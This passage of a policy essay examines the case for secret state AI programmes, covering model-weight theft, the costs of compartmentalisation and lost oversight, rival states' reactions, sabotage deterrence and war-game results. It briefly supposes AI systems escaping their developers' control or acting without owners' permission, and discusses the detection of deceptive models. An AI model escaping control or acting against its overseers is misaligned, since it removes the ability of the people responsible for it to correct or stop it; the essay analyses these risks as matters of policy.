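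Grimes's formula does not cover espionage. Unlike whistleblowers, spies try to keep their leaks secret, so a programme might stay hidden from its own country's citizens and legislature for years after a rival has learned most of its methods. This is the worst outcome for the argument that secrecy protects a lead, because secrecy has failed only against the rival it was meant to stop.

### Stealing the finished model

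According to OSTI, spies probably helped the Soviet Union get the bomb at least 12 to 18 months sooner. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, about four years after the first American one, so espionage may have shortened the American monopoly by between a fifth and a quarter. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce its own plutonium, whereas someone who steals model weights has a finished model and needs only enough chips to run it.

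A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill one terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over a connection that carries a billion bits a second. If the owner limited outgoing traffic to a million bits a second, which is ample for text, the theft would take about three months and would be easier to notice. This is one reason to keep weights behind slow connections, though an insider could still carry them out on a drive.

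A secret programme would have some advantages over a company in preventing theft. It would have no customers, and it could cut its computers off from the internet and search people at the door. But it would be a more valuable target. It would have to recruit from the companies, which Harris and Harris think Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated already. And if the government wanted its agencies to use the model, it might have to copy the weights to several secure sites, each with its own staff.

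Theft can also leave the victim overconfident. Stolen weights are copied, and the original still works as before, so a government could believe that it was a year ahead when its rival was running the same model. American officials made a similar mistake in 1944, even though they knew that people were trying to spy on them.

### What could stay hidden

Small projects would be the easiest to hide, because their size would not reveal the ability the government wanted to keep secret. Ten people with a better training method would not need a special building, and a navy's model for finding submarines might need only a few hundred or a few thousand chips.

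A laboratory that could overtake the companies would be much harder to hide. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is near the upper end of what Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal, but it is only about 7% of the size of Colossus 2. China's government could keep local journalists away from such a laboratory more easily than the American government could, but a Chinese one would probably need more electricity. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia uses about two and a half times as much power per H100-equivalent as Colossus 2.

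A more practical choice is to hide the work inside a facility that everyone can see. A government might openly build a classified data centre, or rent part of a company's, without revealing what it trains there. Rivals could estimate the number of chips but would not know whether the chips were running office software, analysing intercepts or training a frontier model. That could conceal how capable the models were, though a worried rival might assume the worst.

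Technical progress could make smaller sites more dangerous. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for an ability by two-thirds every year. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four, by which time the data centre could be mistaken for a supermarket. Scher and Thiergart also expect developers to get better at training one model across many sites, perhaps with only 5,000 chips at each. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips in total, yet each would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. This is partly why they would rather track chips than search for buildings. A state that split up its programme would still have to buy as many chips, and it would need staff at twenty sites.

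These gains would help a state reach a fixed level of ability in secret more than they would help it stay ahead of the companies, because the companies would become more efficient too. The companies are also building larger data centres. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued for two years, a hidden cluster of 100,000 would shrink from 7% of the largest site to less than 1%. To compete from a site that small, the government would need to find a much more efficient method and keep it from everyone else. Just to match what Colossus 2 can do today, it would need a method about 15 times as efficient as the one used there.

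## What secrecy costs in research and public oversight

A government that successfully hides its AI programme from foreign rivals also hides it from most of its own scientists, legislators and judges. Even people inside the programme know only part of what their colleagues are doing. These problems arise even when secrecy works, and there is also the risk that it fails.

### Knowing only one part of the work

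Secret projects usually compartmentalise information, so people learn only what they need for their own tasks. This limits how much a spy or a careless talker can give away. But researchers often don't know in advance what they will need to know. Two teams may solve the same problem without realising it, or one may spend months on a question that somebody in another building could answer in an afternoon.

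Richard Feynman joined the Manhattan Project as a physics graduate student. In *Los Alamos From Below*, he describes visiting the project's research groups in Chicago. One group had spent three months on a problem and solved it within half an hour of hearing his suggestion.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted tight control over its scientists. He first planned to make Los Alamos a military laboratory and put them in uniform, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. Many of the scientists being recruited objected, and Groves backed down. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, wanted free discussion inside the laboratory and in return accepted strict controls on outside contact.

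Oppenheimer also let scientists from different groups discuss the project at a weekly colloquium. Groves complained that they were talking too much about the project as a whole, and Oppenheimer replied that the meetings were good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules, or of engineering details at the Chicago and Oak Ridge sites, although Los Alamos needed that information.

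The colloquium improved morale and also helped solve technical problems. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Innovation Through Teamwork*, Ben Diven, who worked at Los Alamos, recalls that group leaders described what they were stuck on, and that people outside the group often had important ideas. The same page contrasts this with Germany, where physicists worked without chemists. Both countries had trouble using graphite in reactors. The Americans consulted chemists, who knew about boron and other impurities. The Germans turned to heavy water, which was expensive and slow to make, and never got a reactor running. Disorganisation and snobbery kept the German specialists apart, but secrecy can have the same effect.

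The United States still built the bomb under compartmentalisation, which suited much of the work. Goldberg (1995) points out in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw the scientists' work as only one of many critical parts of the project. A worker watching a dial in a uranium plant did not need to understand bomb design. The colloquium also carried a risk, because Groves's compromise would have let in the Soviet spies Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall.

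AI research is more like designing the atomic bomb than monitoring a dial, because researchers need to know what other teams are doing. A model's strange behaviour might come from its training data, a software bug, or the way another team rewarded it during training. A researcher who can see only one of these may never find the cause.

Strict security can also drive people away. The physicist Edward Condon clashed with Groves over security and soon resigned from Los Alamos, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Edward Condon*. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) warns that isolated computers and intense surveillance could deter the best AI researchers.

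### Uranium that nobody knew how to store

At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the Manhattan Project separated uranium-235, which it needed for a bomb, from the rest of the uranium. Senior staff knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb would work, and the people under them did not know what they were working on at all. Feynman recounts that staff at Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring uranium-235, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting from Los Alamos, against the Army's wishes. Segrè saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle purified uranium the same way. They were astonished when he asked whether it would explode.

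When uranium-235 atoms split, they release neutrons that can split more atoms. With enough uranium in one place, this becomes a chain reaction, whose radiation can kill people nearby. The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and knew the plant would never hold that much purified material, so it thought there was no danger. But water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more easily. Feynman says a hundredth as much uranium could start a deadly reaction in water.

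Feynman inspected the Oak Ridge plant and found more danger than Segrè had reported, including large numbers of boxes on both sides of the same wall. A colonel wanted to give the staff safety rules without the physics behind them. Feynman replied that the staff could not follow rules they did not understand, and the colonel agreed after thinking for five minutes. The engineers then began to make their own calculations and redesign the plant.

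Feynman was a famous storyteller, and events may have been less tidy than he described. But the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History confirms in its biography of him that he helped Oak Ridge's engineers work out how to store material safely. Nobody could notice the danger because Oak Ridge's staff did not know the physics and the physicists at Los Alamos did not know how Oak Ridge handled its uranium.

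Feynman also recalls that young Army recruits at Los Alamos ran calculations on IBM punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them what they were working on, they began to invent better methods and work through the night, and finished nine problems in three months, nine times as fast. Reduced secrecy may not explain the whole gain, because Feynman had also just taken over from a manager who had become distracted by the machines, and the group had learned to run two or three problems at once.

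A simple calculation shows how compartmentalisation hides errors. If *N* people understand a design, and each has an independent probability *q* of noticing a particular mistake, the chance that at least one of them notices is

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

If each person has a 2% chance of catching a mistake, an invented figure, ten people have an 18% chance of catching it and 300 people have a 99.8% chance. Grimes's formula for leaks has the same form, because everyone who might spot a mistake might also talk. On Grimes's preferred estimate, the chance of exposure within five years stays below 1% with 300 people, so telling 300 instead of ten is an easy choice. On the highest estimate, that chance is 30%, and the choice is hard.

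### Eleven thousand secret inventions

Patent secrecy orders from the Second World War are better evidence of the harm secrecy usually does than a few stories from the Manhattan Project, which cannot show what is typical. During the war, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep about 11,200 patent applications secret, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. An inventor who received an order could not get a patent or reveal the invention without permission, and had no right of appeal. In November 1945, the government lifted nearly all the orders at once.

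In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used the sudden end of the secrecy orders to study their effects. Gross identified 8,475 of the applications, 6,353 of which had become patents by 1979. The study left out the Manhattan Project's patents because the government kept those secret after the war.

The first comparison was between firms that had received secrecy orders on most of their wartime patent applications in a field and firms that had received them on only a few. The heavily affected firms were more likely to stop patenting in that field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without government research contracts.

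Gross then looked at what other inventors did with the secret inventions, using a later patent's citation of an earlier one as a sign that the two inventions were closely related. Gross compared citations of secret patents with citations of others from the same field and year, then checked whether the difference depended on how long the secrecy lasted. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from mid-1945 for only a few months.

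Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive at least one citation than those filed in 1940. The difference appeared in citations from patents filed three or four years after the original, then faded. Gross calls this a "lost generation" of inventions. Other inventors eventually built on the secret work, but years later than they otherwise would have.

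Secrecy also delayed sales. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, a chemical company, for new chemical terms from the titles of wartime patents. The 1944 and 1946 editions contained almost none of the terms from secret patents, but by 1949 those terms were as common as terms from other patents.

The policy did protect the secrets. New technical words from the secret patents became more common in books and other patents only in 1945, as the orders ended.

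Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, since a firm can stop patenting and keep inventing in secret. Gross doubts that this explains the results, because large firms would then have reacted more than small ones, but they reacted less.

Gross found no detectable effect of secrecy on later citations of patents from firms with government research contracts, possibly because these firms could ask permission to share secret inventions with trusted partners. This may be the most relevant result for a secret AI programme. A large programme whose staff shared their discoveries freely with one another might likewise lose little. The losses would fall on outside researchers, including those at the companies whose models the government also uses. If those companies soon made the same discoveries, they would lose less from secrecy, but it would also do less to protect the government's lead.

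### Testing a model that outsiders cannot see

The calculation above is too favourable to a closed programme, because three hundred people who share the same training, managers and deadlines may all miss the same mistake. Outsiders are useful because they make different assumptions. For example, GCHQ had to judge for itself whether public-key encryption was secure, but once academics had published RSA, anyone could try to break it.

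Commercial AI models get some of this scrutiny. In May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre evaluate their models before release, according to Business Today's *Microsoft, Google, and xAI to give early access of next-gen AI models* (2026). Once a model is on sale, academics, rival companies and ordinary customers can look for faults and publish them. None of them could examine a classified model, repeat its developers' tests or point out that the developers had chosen the wrong tests.

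A government could give independent testers security clearances, but the testers would have to report in private to officials who might prefer good news. Even the US government's tests of commercial models are hard to check. The White House's voluntary testing framework was still confidential in September 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say who had taken part. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's centre, which is meant to be independent, were also reporting informally to a White House office.

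Semafor's *View* points out that governments do not use secret tests to approve medicines or cars. But it doubts that officials are hiding much, since nobody yet knows how to certify that an AI model is safe. The lack of good tests makes secrecy more harmful. A classified programme could run standard safety tests in secret if good ones existed, but for now it needs critics who can invent better ones.

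### Publishing only the safety research

One proposed remedy is to publish alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, while keeping secret the research that makes models more capable. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that governments should publish their alignment code, training procedures, safety tests and the results of deliberate attempts to make models misbehave. Outsiders would have to reproduce the results before anyone used the model. An independent standards body would decide which research counted as alignment.

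Suppose American researchers find a better way to detect when a model is being deceptive. If they keep it secret, China goes on using less safe methods, and an AI that escaped Chinese control could harm Americans too. Publishing it would make Chinese AI safer while the United States kept its lead in capabilities, so the essay concludes that publication "costs nothing strategically".

That is too optimistic, as the essay's own discussion shows, because some alignment methods also make models more capable. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers makes the models both better behaved and more useful. The essay suggests removing the sensitive details of such methods, which would make the methods harder to reproduce, and accepting a slightly smaller lead where that is impossible.

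Research purely about safety could also help a rival. A general who doubts that an AI will follow orders may keep it away from weapons, and a published method for making it reliable would remove that reason for caution. Accounts of how testers made a model misbehave could help attackers do the same. Detailed test results might show how capable the secret model was. Outsiders could not confirm that a method worked on that model without access to it.

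According to the essay, agencies would not volunteer for any of this, so legislators would have to compel them. The proposal is most practical for general safety tests and for tools that examine a model's internal workings, since these reveal relatively little about how to train a better model. Publishing them would let outsiders check a secret programme's methods, but not its model.

### An AI that could overpower its own country

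Katzke and Futerman argue that a programme meant to protect democracy from a foreign dictatorship could end democracy at home, because whoever controlled an AI that could overpower other states could also overpower their own. The controllers might be a company, a project leader or part of the security services, and their decisive advantage over the rest of the country would make a coup much more likely to succeed. In a race, they would also have built the AI quickly, in secret and without public input.

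The argument addresses people who already believe an AI lead would be decisive. But power over foreign states does not always bring power at home. Nuclear weapons can destroy a foreign country, but they are of little use for running a police force or collecting taxes. An AI that could only find enemy submarines would not help a would-be dictator much either.

A general-purpose AI could be far more useful, because it could replace people a dictator needs. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* points out that dictators have always needed workers to produce wealth and enforcers willing to carry out orders. They have also struggled to find enough trustworthy people to watch everyone else. AI might do all of this work, with no family or neighbours to make it hesitate.

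Katzke and Futerman compare such an AI to a soldier, who should refuse illegal orders. They think it would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. But somebody would have to write those principles and check that the AI followed them. In a secret programme, that job could fall to the same small group the principles were meant to restrain.

American nuclear weapons raise a similar problem, because the president alone can order their use. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with this, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide. A government could also require more than one person to approve uses of its most powerful AI. But this would be harder than for nuclear launches, which are rare, because officials might use an AI thousands of times a day and a group could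 not review each use.

### Who watches a classified programme

In the United States, the House and Senate intelligence committees can question officials in private and influence agencies' budgets, and the law requires the government to keep them informed about intelligence activities. But for the most sensitive covert operations, the president can limit notice to eight leaders of Congress, and a similarly small group is told about some secret military programmes. Members who learn something alarming usually cannot tell voters or consult outside experts.

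At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, or at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk but could not say so. The public found out three months later, when Edward Snowden leaked the evidence.

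Inspectors general work inside the agencies they investigate. They can read secret files and hear complaints from staff, so they may notice problems before Congress does. But the heads of the CIA and the Pentagon can block some investigations on national security grounds, as long as they tell Congress. The president can also dismiss most inspectors general, and Trump dismissed at least 17 in one evening in January 2025.

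Courts can act only when somebody brings a case, and people rarely know that a secret programme has harmed them. In 2013, the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to one NSA surveillance programme because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who sued could not prove that it affected them. The government can also ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, which may end the case. A secret surveillance court repeatedly approved another NSA programme, which collected phone records. After Snowden's leaks made a public challenge possible, a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised that programme.

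An AI programme would be even harder to oversee. A legislator can understand a missile count or a surveillance order, but working out what a model can do takes technical staff and access to the model. Leaks might also become rarer. If AI did the work of thousands of analysts and engineers, far fewer people would be in a position to object or tell anyone.

### When secrecy is worth the price

Even some critics of government secrecy want more of it for AI. Arnold, a political scientist who has written extensively about the harms of excessive secrecy, argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) that making companies publish their safety evaluations would not stop Chinese agents from robbing or sabotaging them. The article cites Harris and Harris's finding that an attack costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre.

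Arnold would match the amount of secrecy to the danger. Developers of low-risk models would have to disclose very little and could carry on as they do now. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to be open about safety, and the state would make them protect their weights and new training methods. The most dangerous models would need government-audited data centres, staff with security clearances, and methods that the state treats as official secrets. Everyone could still know that these projects existed, so the plan would avoid many of the problems of hiding a whole programme. But outside scientists would find the most dangerous models the hardest to examine.

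Some findings are too dangerous to publish. CBS News reports that Anthropic shut down several attempts to use its Claude models for research that might have led to biological weapons. If testers discovered that a model could design such a weapon, publishing the design would be reckless. Semafor makes a similar case for keeping new hacking abilities private. A government can often keep these details secret and still tell the public that a danger exists.

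According to *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, state control could also leave fewer organisations able to misuse AI or lose control of it, but it would put more power into fewer hands.

AI companies are secretive too, and Gibbons points out that a single chief executive can decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. But company employees can speak more freely than people with security clearances, who might go to prison for explaining why they resigned. CBS News reports that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a public statement in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

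## How rival states would react

Even a secret programme that did not harm research or oversight at home would worry governments abroad. It could create a security dilemma, in which each side arms because it fears the other.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when the attacker has the advantage and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A secret AI programme has both problems. Its supporters want it because they expect whoever gains a decisive lead to dominate everyone else. And a model that finds flaws in American networks so that engineers can fix them could also find the same flaws in Chinese networks for an attack.

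Secrecy removes evidence that might reassure a rival, and such evidence is already scarce. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that the available tests are imprecise. Two states could go to war, each expecting to win, and one might not know that the other had already broken into its systems.

A rival that can't check what a government is doing may even believe in a secret programme that doesn't exist. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. Soviet officials still assumed that the Americans would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning them. Partly for that reason, the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history. A government that really was hiding a large AI programme could hardly expect its rivals to trust it more.

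Complete secrecy would avoid this problem, since rivals cannot respond to a programme they do not know about. But a programme large enough to overtake the companies would probably be only partly hidden, which is more dangerous.

### Steal the model or stop the project

Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma over security for any American project to build superintelligence. If foreign spies can get in, rivals will copy the work and keep pace, so the United States will have spent money without gaining a lead. If security is good enough to keep them out, rivals will see a project that may soon leave them defenceless, and they will have reason to attack before it is finished.

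Katzke and Futerman think a rival might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, rather than an all-out nuclear strike, hoping to remove the American lead without starting a wider war. Tight security could make such an attack easier by concentrating the project in a few places. American advocates have also given rivals cause for alarm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

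Suppose that spies have a probability *s* of stealing enough to keep up and that, if they fail, the rival has a probability *a* of attacking. The chance of getting a lead without being attacked is

$$(1-s)(1-a)$$

In an invented example, a secret project faces a 50% chance of theft, which would leave it with no lead, and a 20% chance of provoking an attack if no theft occurs. Overall, it has a 40% chance of an unchallenged lead and a 10% chance of provoking an attack. If better security halves the chance of theft, the chance of an unchallenged lead rises to 60%, but the chance of an attack also rises, to 15%.

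The dilemma is therefore only as serious as *a* is large. Katzke and Futerman assume that states are rational and want above all to survive. Such a state would attack only if

$$e\,p\,D > w\,W$$

Here *p* is the rival's estimate of the chance that the project would let the United States dominate it, and *D* is how bad that would be. The chance that an attack would stop the project is *e*, the chance that it would start a nuclear war is *w*, and *W* is how bad the war would be. Suppose the rival thinks domination and nuclear war are equally bad, and puts both *p* and *e* at 30%. It should then attack only if the risk of nuclear war is below 9%. Missile strikes on American soil would probably carry a higher risk than that. But a covert cyberattack with only a 10% chance of stopping the project would be worthwhile if the risk of war were below 3%. On these assumptions, a rival would resort to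 sabotage long before missile strikes.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that preventive war is likely. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither China nor the United States seems likely to attack a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons. The danger would be much greater if one side had clear evidence that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis because it considered the threat serious enough.

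### Three possible escapes

Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if one of three conditions held. One is that its nuclear-armed rivals had not yet realised how important superintelligence could be. They dismiss this possibility because the United States would then have no race to win. That is slightly hasty, since a government might want to finish before its rivals noticed. But the rivals would have to stay unaware until the programme succeeded, and Americans have been publicly calling for a Manhattan Project for AI since 2024.

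A government could also try to avoid a hostile reaction by misleading rivals about how far the project has got. Katzke and Futerman think its energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements would reveal it. These clues show little about what the AI can do, though, and a government might hide a breakthrough for months, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their cryptographic discoveries. If AI were improving very quickly, that could be long enough to gain a decisive lead. But rivals would still see the data centres and might act without knowing how advanced the project was.

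The remaining possibility is that China would rather race than fight because it thinks it has a good enough chance of winning. Katzke and Futerman object that this requires a dangerously close race, in which both sides put nearly everything into speed. The United States would then lack the comfortable lead that is supposed to give it time for safety work.

A rival might also accept coming second if it expected to catch up soon. The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly in the 1940s by stealing American secrets and building its own bomb, rather than by attacking the United States. The best Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so China has reason to be similarly patient. But a secret programme is meant to stop rivals from catching up, so the better it worked, the less reason China would have to wait.

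### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence, because the rival might use it to dominate them or might lose control of it. If every state knew this, they argue, none would attempt such a bid.

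Rival states could deter a bid for a decisive AI lead by threatening to sabotage it, an arrangement called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would destroy it in return. A state enforcing MAIM could first secretly corrupt a rival's training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. If those failed, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

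Critics object that nobody knows where the red line would be. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which he thinks would be detectable and would take months to produce superintelligence. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies that this leaves almost no time to react. AI companies can automate a little more of their research each month without taking any single step that would justify an attack.

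Rivals would also struggle to tell when a state's AI programme had advanced far enough to warrant sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. The MIRI essay calls this circular, because a state needs to know what its rival is doing before it can credibly threaten sabotage.

It is also doubtful that sabotage would work. Developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have. In the AI war games Abecassis knew of, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither.

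Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, raised similar doubts in a commentary on the strategy, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). They argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could block it. Mazarr restates their case in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

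If sabotage can only delay a project, a state that wants to deter one has to threaten something worse. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* how dangerous such a threat could be. The first Trump administration suggested in its 2018 nuclear policy that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, so American leaders might take a Chinese threat for a bluff.

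Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work and find that none of them clearly holds for AI:

| Nuclear deterrence | AI sabotage |
|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is an unmistakable red line | AI improves in small steps |
| The victim can see the attack coming | A rival may hide its AI or misjudge what it can do |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's methods |
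| The victim can still strike back | Nobody knows whether it could after an AI attack |
| Retaliation is almost certain to work | The owner could rebuild data centres or move the work |
| Weapons do not launch themselves | People might lose control of an AI |
| Both sides understand the situation | Governments have not agreed on any such rules |

Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence because it depends on both sides being ready to strike first, whereas nuclear peace depended on neither being able to gain by doing so. The RAND researchers fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so closely that it misreads ordinary progress as an emergency.

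*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends deterrence and rejects the suggestion that governments would lack the foresight to act. Another reply, a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, argues that states can already spy on and cripple large AI projects, which need huge concentrations of computing power. It also counts theft of model weights as sabotage, because theft narrows the gap between rivals.

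The critics make a good case that MAIM would not keep the peace, but they don't show that rivals would leave a secret programme alone. Sabotage that fails to stop a project can still start a conflict. A very secure programme could make the conflict worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes.

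RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, propose making attacks pointless by making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive them. An industry spread across many companies and sites can survive attacks more easily than one secret laboratory, which an attacker could destroy in a single strike.

### What players did in 43 war games

There has never been a race to superintelligence to study, but people have simulated one in a game called Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game played between September 2020 and July 2024. Katzke and Futerman cite the paper as evidence that a race could lead to war.

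Most sessions had eight to twelve players in four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. In each turn, which represented about two years, a team chose up to two policy actions and decided what AI research to do. It could keep either decision secret. The teams chose at the same time, and a facilitator then worked out what happened, sometimes by rolling dice.

In games that simulate an AI race, players usually split into an American bloc and a Chinese bloc. In "quite a few" games, the trailing bloc attacked to stop the leader from finishing the most advanced AI. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. In about a third of the more recent games, competition for chips led China to invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories.

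Theft was even more common than attack. A team doing secret research often had to win at hacking to win the game. Late in the game, one bloc often led in AI while the other led in hacking, and a successful theft could suddenly erase the AI lead. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same turn.

In the games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that building up cyber forces could be more destabilising than building up conventional ones. They suggest this may be because players had to build up conventional forces in public but could often develop cyber forces in secret.

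The games don't show how often real governments would attack. The facilitators designed the game, decided the results of the players' moves, and then wrote the paper from memory, with record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players already worked on AI or its risks, or were training to, and about half of the games took place in Britain and none in China. Players also faced no real consequences for starting a nuclear war. The games are better evidence that people who believe a lead would be decisive can easily persuade themselves to attack, though real leaders may not believe a lead would be decisive.

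### Whether China is racing

The case for a secret programme assumes that at least one hostile state will seek a decisive lead whatever anyone else does. Americans who make this argument usually mean China. Jacob Helberg of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission told Reuters in 2024 that China was "racing towards AGI". But the commission's report of almost 800 pages mentioned AGI only a few times, always when recommending that the United States race to build it, and gave no evidence that China was doing so.

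China certainly wants to be a leader in AI. Its 2017 national plan aimed to make it the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion). These are ambitious industrial goals, but a state seeking to dominate the world with superintelligence would be unlikely to measure its success by sales.

Chinese companies provide stronger signs. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's ultimate goal was superintelligence. DeepSeek's planned one-gigawatt data centre also points to large ambitions. The Chinese government could use these companies' work if it decided to race. But companies' ambitions are a poor guide to what their government is doing. American companies were also pursuing superintelligence while the US government struggled to buy enough chips for its intelligence agencies.

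Writing in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues concluded that China did not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They saw neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and China was not publicly talking or behaving as if it were trying to beat the United States. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the US government believes that story. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge some contrary evidence, including a 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

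Mazarr reports a similar view from studies of what Chinese officials think. Most of these studies find that Chinese experts see AI as a gradual competition in which using the technology matters as much as having the best model, and that they do not think China is about to suffer a sudden strategic defeat.

Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models, which would be odd for China to allow if it were seeking a decisive lead. But the companies may have better models that they have not released. China could also have a secret government programme, and it could publicly call for cooperation even if it did. There is good evidence that China wants to compete with the United States in AI, but only weak evidence that it is trying to win a decisive advantage through superintelligence.

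China could change its mind, and Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race might push it to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American programme would lower China's chance of a decisive lead by 10 percentage points if China were already racing, but raise it by 10 points if China were not, by provoking it to start. If *r* is the probability that China is already racing, the expected change in percentage points is

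$$-10r + 10(1-r) = 10 - 20r$$

Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that China is already racing should expect the programme to raise China's chance of a lead by 4 percentage points. The programme would lower that chance only if China were more likely than not to be racing already. A government might still want the programme for reasons other than its effect on China's chance of a lead. But finding out what China is doing would cost far less than a programme the size of the Manhattan Project, and could change the decision.

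### The race against a German bomb

The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942 to build an atomic bomb before Germany did, but the German leadership had decided against a crash programme two months earlier. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler feared that Germany would get the bomb first. The German leadership's experts, however, thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and German industry was already short of materials and workers.

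The Allies' fear was reasonable. Germany had excellent physicists, and a bomb in German hands alone would have been catastrophic. Even a small chance of that could justify an expensive precaution. The Allies did not know about the German decision, so they went on racing. They found good evidence that Germany had no serious bomb programme only in November 1944, when an American intelligence team searched a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg.

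The Allies started the Manhattan Project to keep ahead of Germany. It also gave the Soviet Union, then their ally, a reason to build its own bomb, and so helped start an arms race. Stalin approved a small programme during the war and a crash effort after Hiroshima.

US officials made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when they predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach America. The United States rushed to build more of its own, but a 1961 intelligence estimate found that the Soviet Union had only four, compared with about 40 American ones. Governments can also underestimate their rivals. Some American officials had expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years.

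The Allies knew little about how close Germany was to an atomic bomb, whereas anyone can test China's public AI models. It is harder to determine what China's government intends to do with AI, which can't be inferred from a model's test scores.

Better intelligence helps only if a government is willing to act on it. The discovery in Strasbourg did not stop the Manhattan Project. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first atomic test, and the United States used the bomb against Japan, which had no serious bomb programme either. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on the bomb, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed.

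## How a race changes the risk of losing control

Unlike an atomic bomb, a superintelligence might act without its owners' permission, so a state could win the race, avoid a war and still lose control of what it had built. The argument's sixth premise is that dangers like this are smaller than the danger of falling behind. Racing could make that premise less likely to be true, because developers in a hurry take fewer precautions.

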